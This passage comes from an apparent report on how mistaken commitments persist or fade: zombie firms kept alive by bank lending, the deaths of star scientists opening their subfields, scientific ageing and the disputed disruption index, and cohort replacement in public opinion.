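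Rescuers can have personal motives too. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials who supervise failing state firms prefer to keep them afloat and hope for a recovery, because privatising them would mean recognising the loss and the officials' own failure.

### Japan's zombie firms

Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that German and Japanese finance, in which large banks supported companies for years, resembled the pattern of slow and profitable projects. Around the time their article appeared, Japan was becoming the standard example of what can go wrong with such lending. Share prices had fallen by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their banks, but the banks kept lending to them.

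Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, traced Japanese banks' continued lending to failing firms mainly to rules on bank capital. A bank that called in a bad loan usually had to write off some of its capital, and many banks were already close to the international minimum. A loan classed as "at risk" usually required reserves of 70% of its value, while a restructured loan required 15% at most. The government was also urging banks to lend more to small firms. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the second loan at least earns money, but a Japanese bank could gain from a second loan that lost money if it delayed the write-off.

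Economists call firms that survive in this way zombies, but a balance sheet doesn't show which firms they are. Caballero and colleagues identified them by their cheap credit. For each listed company, they calculated the least interest it could plausibly have paid, using prime lending rates for its bank loans and the lowest recent rate on convertible bonds for its bonds, and counted it as a zombie if it paid less. They left profits out of the test because otherwise a finding that zombies do badly would be true by definition.

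By this test, about 30% of listed companies were zombies in the early 2000s, compared with 5% to 15% up to 1993. They were mostly smaller companies and held about 15% of all assets. Zombies' share of assets rose from 3% to 10% in manufacturing, which faced foreign competition, and from 4% to 20% in construction, which faced very little.

Caballero and colleagues also tried other versions of the test, which give quite different shares for the same companies in 2002:

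| Test | Zombies' share of assets, 2002 |
|---|---|
| Paid less than the minimum in 2002 | 15.0% |
| Paid less than the minimum three years in a row | 8.7% |
| As the first test, but leaving out companies with investment-grade bonds | 10.7% |
| Graded score that also counts companies near the minimum, highest of three years | 28.2% |

The share had risen under every test used, but its level is much less certain. The basic test can miss a struggling company if a bank lends it new money at normal rates to repay old loans.

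### Harm to healthy firms and entrants

Zombie firms lose money themselves and also harm the firms they compete with. They keep workers whom other firms could hire and sell goods below cost, so wages are higher and prices lower than if the zombies had closed. This reduces other firms' profits. In Caballero and colleagues' model, a new firm therefore has to be more productive than some existing firms to be worth starting.

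They tested this on between 1,844 and 2,506 listed companies a year from 1981 to 2002. They related each company's investment, hiring and productivity to the zombies' share of its industry's assets, allowing healthy companies and zombies to respond differently. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, healthy companies' annual investment was lower by about 2.3% of their capital, and their employment growth was about 0.7 percentage points lower. Zombies cut back less. Over 1993–2002, the typical healthy wholesaler invested less than it would have if the zombies' share had stayed at its earlier average. The total shortfall was 43% of its capital, or more than three and a half years of investment. Counting only the harm to healthy companies beyond the harm to zombies, the shortfall was 17%.

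The evidence on entry is weaker. Listed companies are rarely new, so Caballero and colleagues used official surveys of job creation, which include estimates for newly opened workplaces. In the sectors where zombies had increased most, job creation fell most and job destruction rose least, but the comparison covered only four broad sectors. The paper also cites studies finding that in many Japanese industries the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived, so exit may have been removing the wrong firms.

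### Other countries, and after the pandemic

Researchers comparing countries mostly use interest cover, a company's operating profit divided by its interest bill, to identify zombie firms. At the OECD, Müge Adalet McGowan, Dan Andrews and Valentine Millot counted a firm as a zombie if it was at least ten years old and its interest cover had been below 1 for three years running. The age limit excludes young firms still relying on investors' money.

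This test and the Japanese one can give different results for the same firm. Suppose a firm owes 100, earns 1.5 before interest and should be paying at least 2% on its debt. If its bank charges 1.2%, the firm is a zombie by the Japanese test. But the subsidy raises its interest cover to 1.25, which is why it passes the OECD test.

Adalet McGowan and her colleagues estimated that zombie firms held about 19% of firms' capital in Italy and 16% in Spain in 2013. Where zombies held more of an industry's capital, healthy firms invested and hired less, and young firms found it harder to expand.

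Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements studied listed companies in 14 advanced economies. By a test like the OECD's, the share of zombies rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to 12% in 2016. When they also required a low stock-market value relative to the company's assets, a sign that investors expected no recovery, the 2016 share was 6%. They linked the increase partly to falling interest rates, which reduced the pressure on weak companies to restructure or close.

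Governments supported firms on a much larger scale during the pandemic. Company insolvencies in England and Wales fell from about 17,000 in 2019 to under 13,000 in 2020, despite a severe recession, and then rose to about 25,000 in 2023, the most in thirty years. Mathieu Cros, Anne Epaulard and Philippe Martin found a similar drop in French bankruptcies in 2020. Low productivity and heavy debt predicted which French firms failed, much as they had in 2019, so the support reduced the number of failures without making them random.

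Higher interest rates then made the support more expensive. The Japanese research firm Teikoku Databank estimated that about 250,000 of the country's companies, or 17%, were zombies in the 2022 financial year, and its estimate fell the year after. In 2024 Japanese bankruptcies passed 10,000 for the first time in 11 years. That June the Associated Press counted nearly 7,000 listed companies around the world that had gone three years without earning enough to cover their interest, about 2,000 of them American.

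Counts of zombie firms based on interest cover need care when interest rates change. A company that earns 3 and owes 100 has an interest cover of 1.5 at a 2% rate and 0.6 at 5%. Its business is no worse, but after three years at the higher rate it would count as a zombie under the OECD test.

### Arguments for rescue

Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini argued that the usual method cannot properly measure the harm zombies do to healthy firms, because a bad year both creates zombies and changes which firms are left in the healthy group. For example, suppose ten firms are growing at −6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9% a year, and the shrinking ones count as zombies. The one zombie shrinks by 6% and the healthy firms grow by 5% on average, a gap of 11 points. If a recession takes 3.5 points off every firm's growth, there are four zombies, shrinking by 3.5% on average, and six healthy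 firms, growing by 3% on average, a gap of 6.5 points. A researcher would find that healthy firms' growth advantage over zombies fell as zombies became more common, although no firm had affected another.

Caballero and colleagues' test avoids the crudest form of this problem because it sorts companies by the interest they pay, not by their performance. When they added controls for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, the effect on investment hardly changed, but the effect on hiring weakened. Once they also controlled for each company's sales growth, the hiring effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They ran a similar investment regression on American companies for 1995–2004 and found no effect. They took this as a sign that the method does not produce the result automatically, although American data on company debt are poorer.

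Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini studied Italy between 2008 and 2013 using records of almost every loan between a bank and a firm. Banks short of capital were less likely to cut lending to firms that were not viable, and more healthy firms failed as a result. The effect on the growth of healthy firms was negligible. Weak banks in Japan had behaved in much the same way, but with much more damage to other firms' growth.

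Many zombies also recover. In later work on listed companies, Banerjee and Hofmann found that about 25% of zombies eventually left the market and about 60% stopped being zombies. Shin-ichi Fukuda and Jun-ichi Nakamura found that most of Japan's zombies recovered in the first half of the 2000s, helped by cutting staff and selling assets. Such recoveries are a form of error correction, though a slow and expensive one. The recovered companies in Banerjee and Hofmann's data still performed worse than companies that had never been zombies, and often relapsed. Some of the 60% may never have been in serious trouble, since a test that includes companies with temporary problems will record many recoveries.

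The case for rescue is strongest in a slump, when sound firms also run out of cash. Their customers stop paying, the likeliest buyers of their equipment are short of money too, and liquidation breaks up trained teams that are hard to put back together. Caballero himself, with Mohamad Hammour, found in 2005 that recessions don't speed up restructuring, although some American officials during the Depression had thought the purge would do the economy good. In American manufacturing, job losses surged in recessions, but so few jobs moved afterwards that total restructuring over the whole episode was lower than it would have been without a recession.

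Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan and two colleagues estimated that, without pandemic support, the failure rate of small and medium-sized firms across 17 countries would have risen by about nine percentage points in 2020. They also asked whether support had only postponed those failures until 2021, and found that postponement alone would cause few failures that year. They thought a sudden cut in bank lending was a bigger danger, because it would mostly hit firms that could otherwise have survived 2021 without help.

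## Death and retirement among scientists

Universities rarely dismiss a tenured professor for being wrong, so scientists mostly leave their positions by retiring or dying, which removes those who are right as well as those who are wrong.

### Early tests of Planck's principle

The first tests of Planck's principle asked whether older scientists accept a new theory more slowly than younger ones. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in the decade after its publication in 1859. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted that species evolve. In 1988 Peter Messeri found that older geologists had, if anything, accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. Geoffrey Gorham's 1991 article on the principle concerned James Jeans, a British physicist who defended the classical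 theory of radiation against Planck's, then accepted Planck's in his thirties. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) cite the 1978 and 1991 papers and a 1995 paper by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker, and conclude that the idea of slower acceptance among established scientists has found little support when tested.

These tests cover only half of the principle, the claim that opponents don't convert. A naturalist who was already working in 1859 and accepted evolution by 1869 had changed his mind, so Hull and his colleagues were measuring whether scientists changed their minds, and age made little difference. The tests don't show whether scientists trained later started out with fewer errors.

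Darwin's theory and plate tectonics are also unusual cases. Azoulay and colleagues point out that such revolutions are rare and that ignoring one has serious consequences for scientists. They expected a scientist's standing to matter more in what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the everyday research within a settled framework, where a single result is unlikely to end an argument.

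### The deaths of 452 life scientists

Azoulay and colleagues compared research topics that had lost a leading scientist with similar topics that had not. They started with 12,935 eminent life scientists, about 5% of the profession in the United States, chosen for large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while they were still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% suddenly.

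Azoulay and colleagues defined each subfield narrowly. They took every paper from the five years before a star scientist's death on which the star was last author, the usual position for the head of a life-science laboratory. Each paper defined one subfield, made up of the articles most similar to it in title, abstract and subject keywords. They found these articles with a tool in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. The tool ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield can include work by scientists who never collaborated with the star. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve such last-author papers and therefore twelve subfields. One of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, contained 72 related articles.

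The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive. Each comparison subfield grew out of a paper from the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, with similar numbers of authors and citations and a lead scientist of about the same age. For example, one match for Herskowitz's spore paper was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson, which *Science* also published in 1998.

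Most subfields were shrinking whether or not their star had died. Publications peaked about two years before the death, or the corresponding year for the comparison group, and then declined. The effect of a death is the difference between the two declines. Suppose outsiders publish 10 papers a year in each of two subfields, and a few years later they publish 8 in the one whose star is alive and 8.7 in the one whose star has died. The death then counts as raising their output by about 9%, although they published less in both.

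After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, followed the same pattern. Co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers produced about 105 (11 × 0.79 + 89 × 1.086). This overall gain could be due to chance.

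The changes grew over the following years. The two groups had moved in parallel before the deaths, and outsiders' papers increased after both sudden and expected deaths. This makes it unlikely that the stars who died had simply worked in fields that were about to change.

The increase was concentrated among the papers that later attracted the most citations:

| Outsiders' papers, ranked by long-run citations among all papers of the same year | Change after a star's death |
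|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last is clearly positive but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 61%.

The new papers dealt with the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited any of its existing work did not rise. The newcomers also cited more recent research.

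The scientists who moved into a subfield after its star died had mostly published little or nothing on the topic before. They were not the star's established rivals within the subfield, and they were not necessarily young, though Planck expected a new generation to take over. Their total output of papers and grants did not rise after they arrived, so the new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In this report's terms, a death led to replacement in one subfield and reallocation across the rest of biomedicine. Other topics lost these scientists' attention, and nobody knows what they would have found there.

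### How stars kept outsiders away

A powerful scientist could block newcomers by rejecting their grant applications or papers. But in the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel and only three edited a journal. Leaving out the panelists and editors hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because challenging a famous scientist looked like a bad use of their time. When they split the stars at the median by citations, the death of a more-cited star raised outsiders' output by 13%, compared with 4% for a less-cited one. When they split by grant money, the figures were 18% and 1%. A dominant scientist's presence may be enough to discourage entry, even if that scientist does nothing to prevent it. This deterrence leaves almost no evidence, since nobody records the papers that outsiders decided not to write, and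 it could last indefinitely if the incumbent never had to leave.

If a star's allies control a field's resources, they may keep newcomers out after the star dies, leaving the field much as it was. Among the more-cited stars, deaths raised outsiders' output by about 14% where few or none of the star's co-authors had recently served on NIH grant panels. There was no increase where more of them had, but this group was small and the estimate is uncertain. Outsiders also moved in less where the star's co-authors received a larger share of the subfield's grants, and where its researchers mostly collaborated with one another. These differences all point in the same direction, but some could be due to chance. They are also correlations, and subfields with powerful insiders may differ in other ways.

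Azoulay and colleagues give good evidence that a dominant scientist's death changes what other people work on. Their evidence that the change corrects errors is weaker, because they do not show that any of the dead scientists was wrong. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract by being fashionable, and the newcomers' papers mostly did not overturn earlier findings. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether the change was good for science overall. Control by a leading scientist may help a young field build on shared methods, and the prospect of that control may encourage people to take risks.

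The effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and for older stars it was small and statistically uncertain. Perhaps older stars' reputations no longer deterred anyone, or their topics had already been worked through. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that making 70-year-olds retire would open up their fields in the same way. Biomedical researchers also cluster in many small subfields around individual laboratories, so the result may not hold in other disciplines. In particle physics, where a field depends on a few huge machines, insiders may be more likely to succeed one another. In mathematics, where people often work alone, outsiders may be able to enter a field while its leading figures are still alive.

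### Career age and disruption

In May 2026 Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* in *Science*. They followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, each with at least three papers, and measured academic age as years since first publication.

One study distinguished novel papers, which link ideas that nobody had connected before, from disruptive papers, which replace established ideas with new ones. As scientists grew older, their work became more novel and less disruptive. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every broad field. If the measure is sound, older scientists keep contributing, but they do less of the work that would remove an established error.

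Scientists' references also got older, by about a month for each year of career. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared about two years before the scientist's own first publication. Wu, who learned network theory as a graduate student, told Pittwire that he now recommends twenty-year-old papers to his students. Cui and his co-authors also compared preprints with the published versions and found signs that older reviewers steer authors towards older references.

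Someone who cited the same papers throughout a career would see the average age of those references rise by twelve months a year, so a rise of one month a year means that the typical scientist is still replacing most references with newer ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Cui, Wu and Evans found that the average age of references rose from about eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. They also found that scientists became more likely to criticise other people's papers as they aged, and that the criticism fell disproportionately on younger authors. Topics turned over more slowly in fields with more scientists at least twenty years into their careers. The ageing came before the slowdown more often than after it, but Cui, Wu and Evans said they could not identify the cause.

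The claim about disruption depends on an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. To calculate it for a paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (j), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (k). Then:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper or its references. If six cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. This counts as disruption, because readers seem to have stopped needing the older work. If two cite only the new paper, six cite both and two cite only the references, D is −0.4, and the new paper counts as having developed the older work. D ranges from −1 to 1.

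The index does not depend on whether a paper is correct, or even widely read. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) gives the example of a paper with only three later papers in the count, two that cite it without its references and one that cites both. It scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, although nobody would call it a breakthrough. By the same formula, a paper that cites obscure local work nobody else uses scores 1, the maximum, if one later paper cites it without that work.

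Larrègue and Gingras then used the *Science* paper's data to identify the countries its chart had left unlabelled. Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of articles with a positive score, at 57.5% and 56%. India ranked 26th with 34.3% and China 66th with 26.9%, although the *Science* paper had presented both as examples of young and disruptive scientific workforces. Average career age was almost the same in Iraq, Nigeria and China, at 5.2 to 5.5 years, so it cannot explain why Iraq's share was twice China's. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged about 2,600 authors, compared with about 40,000 for the ten with the lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of Western references with local ones.

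This objection is serious when the index is used to compare countries. It matters less when the index is used to compare the same scientists at different ages, because scientists usually stay in the same country and field. But citing habits can also change with age, and the index does not separate a change in habits from a loss of originality. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the data show only that younger researchers cite differently from older ones.

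Citation-based measures of disruption probably do fall as scientists age, but it is much less clear what they measure. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a 2026 inventory of the literature, lists many studies that report falling disruption over time. One of them analysed images of Japanese woodblock prints instead of citations and found a decline in creativity from the late 1840s. Another found that scientists explore new topics most in mid-career and that senior scientists more often exploit what they already know, which doesn't fit a steady decline from youth. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) retested the ageing result with several alternative measures and found that all of them declined with academic age. It also concluded that the disruption index may mostly capture generalisation, or work that combines ideas from different fields, rather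 than the ability to change a field's foundations.

### The end of mandatory retirement in the United States

If older scientists hold on to older ideas, rules that keep them in their jobs longer might slow a country's science. The *Science* paper tested this using the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994. Steimer (2026), a University of Chicago announcement titled *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling, and Larrègue and Gingras repeat the claim.

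The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-592* (1986) amended the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 to prohibit mandatory retirement for almost all workers. It made a temporary exception for universities, which could still require tenured professors to retire at 70. The exception lasted from 1 January 1987 to 31 December 1993, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for employees serving under a contract of unlimited tenure*. According to the National Academies, Congress compromised between people who wanted full protection for professors and people who feared that later retirements would leave no room for new faculty, "who are traditionally a source of new ideas". The second group was in effect defending a version of Planck's principle.

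Universities had known since 1986 that the exception would end, so professors and administrators had seven years to prepare. Any sudden change in 1994 would be easier to interpret if the exception had ended unexpectedly, as it might have through a court ruling.

The *Science* paper compared the average age of references in American and British papers before and after 1994, and concluded that the end of mandatory retirement had caused American scientists to cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras found this unconvincing. The difference between the countries was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. They extended the comparison and found that references had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994, with no visible break in that year. In the Web of Science, a different citation database, the average age of references from 1995 to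 2024 was 10.0 years in American papers and 9.9 in British ones.

The size of the change is another reason for doubt. If scientists' references get a month older with each year of their careers, references that are 0.3 years older correspond to a workforce about three and a half years further into its careers on average. A few more professors in their seventies could hardly have raised that average so much in five years, so they are unlikely to explain the older references unless they also strongly influenced what their younger colleagues cited.

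Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still require professors to retire but do not score higher on disruption than the United States. This result is awkward for the *Science* paper, but it is weak evidence about retirement in general, because the countries differ in many other ways and Larrègue and Gingras reject the disruption score itself.

The rule also left many professors unaffected. *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) reports earlier findings that only about half of the professors employed at 65 were still employed at 69, both before and after the rule ended. Some universities had never had a retirement age, and others made exceptions. The rule did lead some professors to retire, since retirements had spiked at 70 and 71 and the spikes disappeared once it ended.

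Fons-Rosen and colleagues then asked why American science faculties had aged so much. They used directories of chemistry departments that listed professors' years of birth, and built a simulation from actual rates of hiring and leaving. It starts with 3,250 chemists. In the first decade, 95% of those aged about 70 leave, along with 76% of those aged about 60 and around 30% of those aged 40 to 50, for a total of 1,245 departures. Universities hire three people for each departure, so 3,735 new chemists join. The simulation repeats this for each later decade with that decade's rates, and closely reproduces the real rise in average age, from about 39 in the 1960s to 53 in the 2000s.

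To find out how much each cause contributed, they reran the simulation with everything fixed at its 1960s value except one factor:

| Factor allowed to change | Share of the ageing reproduced |
|---|---|
| Later retirement | 6.4% |
| Older age on entry | 26.4% |
| Fewer new professors for each departure | about half |
| Fewer new professors and later retirement together | about 80% |

Hiring mattered most because of the boom of the 1960s, when federal research money and student numbers both surged. For each chemist who left, universities hired three in the 1960s, 1.4 in the 1970s and fewer than one in the 1980s. Later retirement had little effect alone but much more in combination with the hiring boom, because it came just as the large group hired in the 1960s reached retirement age. Blau and Weinberg likewise attribute most of the recent ageing of American scientists in general to the size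 of the baby-boom cohort, and a smaller part to the fall in retirements, which the 1994 change partly caused.

The toy model at the start of this report assumed that one newcomer arrives for each departure, but a university can hire more people without anyone leaving. In these simulations, a shortage of entrants aged the profession more than the survival of incumbents did. Each generation of chemists also published more at a given age than the one before. Paper counts are a poor measure of error, but if newer cohorts are better trained, hiring more of them may renew a field more effectively than forcing older professors out.

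### Scientists who change fields

The outsiders who moved into a subfield after its star scientist died were often experienced, which suggests that experienced scientists can renew a field by moving into it, as young scientists can. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 49 million publications by 3 million scientists from 1900 to 2020. Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu contributed to both this study and the *Science* paper.

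They measured how fast a scientist moves into new fields by fitting a curve in which the number of fields grows as the number of publications to the power β. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, while the particle physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had 0.23. A tenfold increase in publications implies about five times as many fields for Simon and 1.7 times as many for Abbiendi.

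Lin and colleagues sorted 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years into quarters by how much they changed fields. The chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 5% fell with age in every quarter. But those who changed fields most had a higher chance throughout, and late in their careers they were about as likely to write such a paper as the most specialised quarter were at the start of theirs. They were also less attached to the literature of their student years. Papers that cited many fields at once were less likely to score as highly disruptive, so citing widely does not explain their advantage.

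The evidence is observational and uses the disputed index. People who change fields may already have been more original, and the index may favour them for reasons unrelated to originality. For example, a newcomer may cite work from an old field that readers in the new one don't know. If those readers cite the newcomer's paper without its references, the score rises regardless of the paper's quality. But the finding fits Azoulay and colleagues' results, which came from a different method. If it holds up, a change of field gives the new field an entrant without any incumbent having to leave, and the entrant has to drop some old habits, which makes revision easier.

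Scientists who change fields publish fewer papers a year than specialists, and universities tend to reward output. Doctoral students tend to range about as widely as their supervisors. In all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined, the share of new scientists who went on to range widely fell over the twentieth century, most sharply in the natural sciences.

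## Generational replacement in public opinion and moral views

Old opinions disappear from whole populations as well as from sciences. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*). Some of the law's supporters had changed their minds and others had died. How much each process contributes to such shifts matters for predicting how moral views would change if people lived much longer.

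### Age, period and cohort

The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in a 1928 essay that the events of people's youth shape their outlook for life, so a society renews itself through newcomers who encounter its culture afresh. He divided each generation into units that respond to the same events in different ways, and did not expect people of the same age to agree. *Discourse of Generations*, a study of opinions on same-sex marriage, likewise found that a cohort's influence on its members varied with their social position within it.

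The demographer Norman Ryder called the process by which births make up for deaths "demographic metabolism". In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965), he argued that each year's new cohort may threaten a society's stability but also gives it an opportunity to change.

A gap in opinion between young and old may reflect aging rather than lasting differences between cohorts. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of 30-year-olds accept some practice, but only 30% of 70-year-olds do. If this is an age effect, people become less accepting as they grow older, and only 30% of today's 30-year-olds will accept the practice when they reach 70. With a cohort effect, 60% of them would still accept it at that age. A period effect, such as the influence of a war or a court ruling, would shift opinion in every age group at once.

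Waiting until 2040 would not settle the matter. If acceptance among the former 30-year-olds is still 60%, their views may never have moved, or ageing may have lowered their acceptance by 30 points while social change raised it by 30. Because age is always the current year minus the year of birth, survey data alone cannot separate the effects of age, period and birth year. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* notes that hundreds of articles have produced little agreement on how to handle this problem.

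### Dividing up a change in opinion

A more modest question is how much of a change took place within cohorts and how much came from one cohort succeeding another. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, showed how to estimate this from repeated surveys, which put the same question to a new sample of people each time. He applied the method to American views on gender roles from 1972 to 1988. It fits a straight line to the answers:

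support = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

Then:

change within cohorts = b × (years between first and last survey)

cohort replacement = c × (rise in the average birth year)

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) separates change within cohorts from the effect of cohort replacement in answers to a GSS question about sex between two adults of the same sex. The share of Americans who answered "not wrong at all" rose from about 12% in 1973 to 58% in 2018. Within a cohort, acceptance rose by 0.60 percentage points a year, or 27 points over 45 years. Each later year of birth added 0.42 points, and the average respondent in 2018 was born about 41 years later than in 1973, so cohort replacement added about 17 points.

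| Period | Total change (points) | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts don't add up exactly to the total because opinion did not follow a straight line. Replacement pushed acceptance upwards throughout, but until 1991 existing cohorts were becoming less accepting, which cancelled out its effect. Acceptance began to rise rapidly when those cohorts started becoming more accepting.

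In Price equation terms, the third column is revision and the fourth is entry and exit. There is no reallocation term because a survey gives everyone's answer the same weight. The split isn't clean, since ageing can affect both columns. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance and other characteristics, the replacement effect for the whole period fell by 46%. Much of the effect may therefore have come from new cohorts having more schooling and going to church less. That still counts as replacement, but it works through the conditions in which people grow up.

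*Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* splits the fall in support for laws against interracial marriage in a similar way and finds that both processes contributed, in proportions that also varied from one period to the next.

### Do adults change their minds?

Repeated surveys track groups, so they cannot show whether any particular person changed. Kiley and Vaisey used GSS panels that interviewed the same adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models. In the active updating model, people change their minds and the change lasts, so their latest answer is the best guide to their next one. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency and strays from it only temporarily, so an answer from four years ago is as good a guide as one from two years ago. The two can be combined:

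expected answer in wave 3 = α + β × [φ × (answer in wave 2) + (1 − φ) × (answer in wave 1)]

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ measures how much the more recent answer counts. A φ of 0.5 is consistent with settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 indicates lasting change.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, or 0.8% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. This question had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others.

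Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 attitudes and habits and found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them. On most, less than 1% of people changed lastingly in two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. Where age made a difference, the young usually changed more. On political ideology and on whether people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a different statistical method to more than 500 GSS questions and found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

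These results may understate how much people change. A panel covers only four years. If 0.4% of people lastingly changed their minds each year, all in the same direction, about 15% would have done so after forty years. Random errors in the answers also look like temporary change and push φ towards 0.5. More seriously, the constant α absorbs any change that all respondents share, so φ would not reflect everyone becoming slightly more tolerant together.

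Such shared movements do seem to occur. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a large study in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in which people's values shifted in predictable ways over their lives. People can change in similar ways while the differences between them stay much the same.

Philipp Lersch argued in 2023 that people's views depend on their position in society throughout life, so new relationships, jobs and constraints can change those views well into adulthood. According to Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Lersch agrees with Kiley and Vaisey that lasting change happens and that it is small compared with the differences between people, but they disagree about why adults' views are so stable. Those views may have set early, or adults' circumstances may not have changed much.

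Keskintürk tested this with household surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain that followed the same people for up to 36 years. He compared how 40 measures of political belief changed in people who did and did not go through each of six events (marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement). None of the events had a substantive effect, regardless of the person's age at the time or interest in politics. This counts against Lersch's explanation, at least for politics, but leaves open whether people respond to public events that reach everybody at once.

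Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) tried to settle the debate over whether people change by measuring how much they do. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within individuals is common but generally small. In the United States, such change is less common among college graduates than among other people.

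### Same-sex marriage

Views on gay rights were the most striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's data. All six GSS questions on the subject showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this, because Democratic leaders, including Barack Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage during those years and some Republican leaders followed.

Older Americans' views on same-sex marriage changed almost as much as those of younger Americans. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, support rose after 2004 from 20% to 49% among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980. The older group, aged between 59 and 76 in 2004, remained less supportive than the young, but a gain of 29 points at that age suggests that old people can change their minds about a moral question.

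Comparing the same age group in different years can exaggerate how much people changed their minds. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same Sex Marriage* (2021) cites GSS figures in which support among 18- to 34-year-olds rose from 47% in 2006 to 71% in 2014. About half of the 2014 group had been under 18 in 2006, so the rise reflects both people changing their minds and new people entering the age group.

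It is harder to say why so many people changed their minds. People with gay friends or relatives are more likely to support same-sex marriage, but gay people may also be more likely to come out to those they expect to be accepting. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that change within cohorts sped up after Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, but they do not claim that the law caused it.

Rosenfeld (2017) begins *Moving a Mountain* by observing that most American attitudes are fairly stable. The Economist examined eight questions and found that on six of them, generational turnover accounted for more of the movement than changes within generations. The exceptions were same-sex marriage and the legalisation of marijuana, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift on marijuana mainly to cohort replacement. The difference may come from Kiley and Vaisey's method, since if nearly everyone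 drifted towards legalisation, each generation's average would rise but φ would not.

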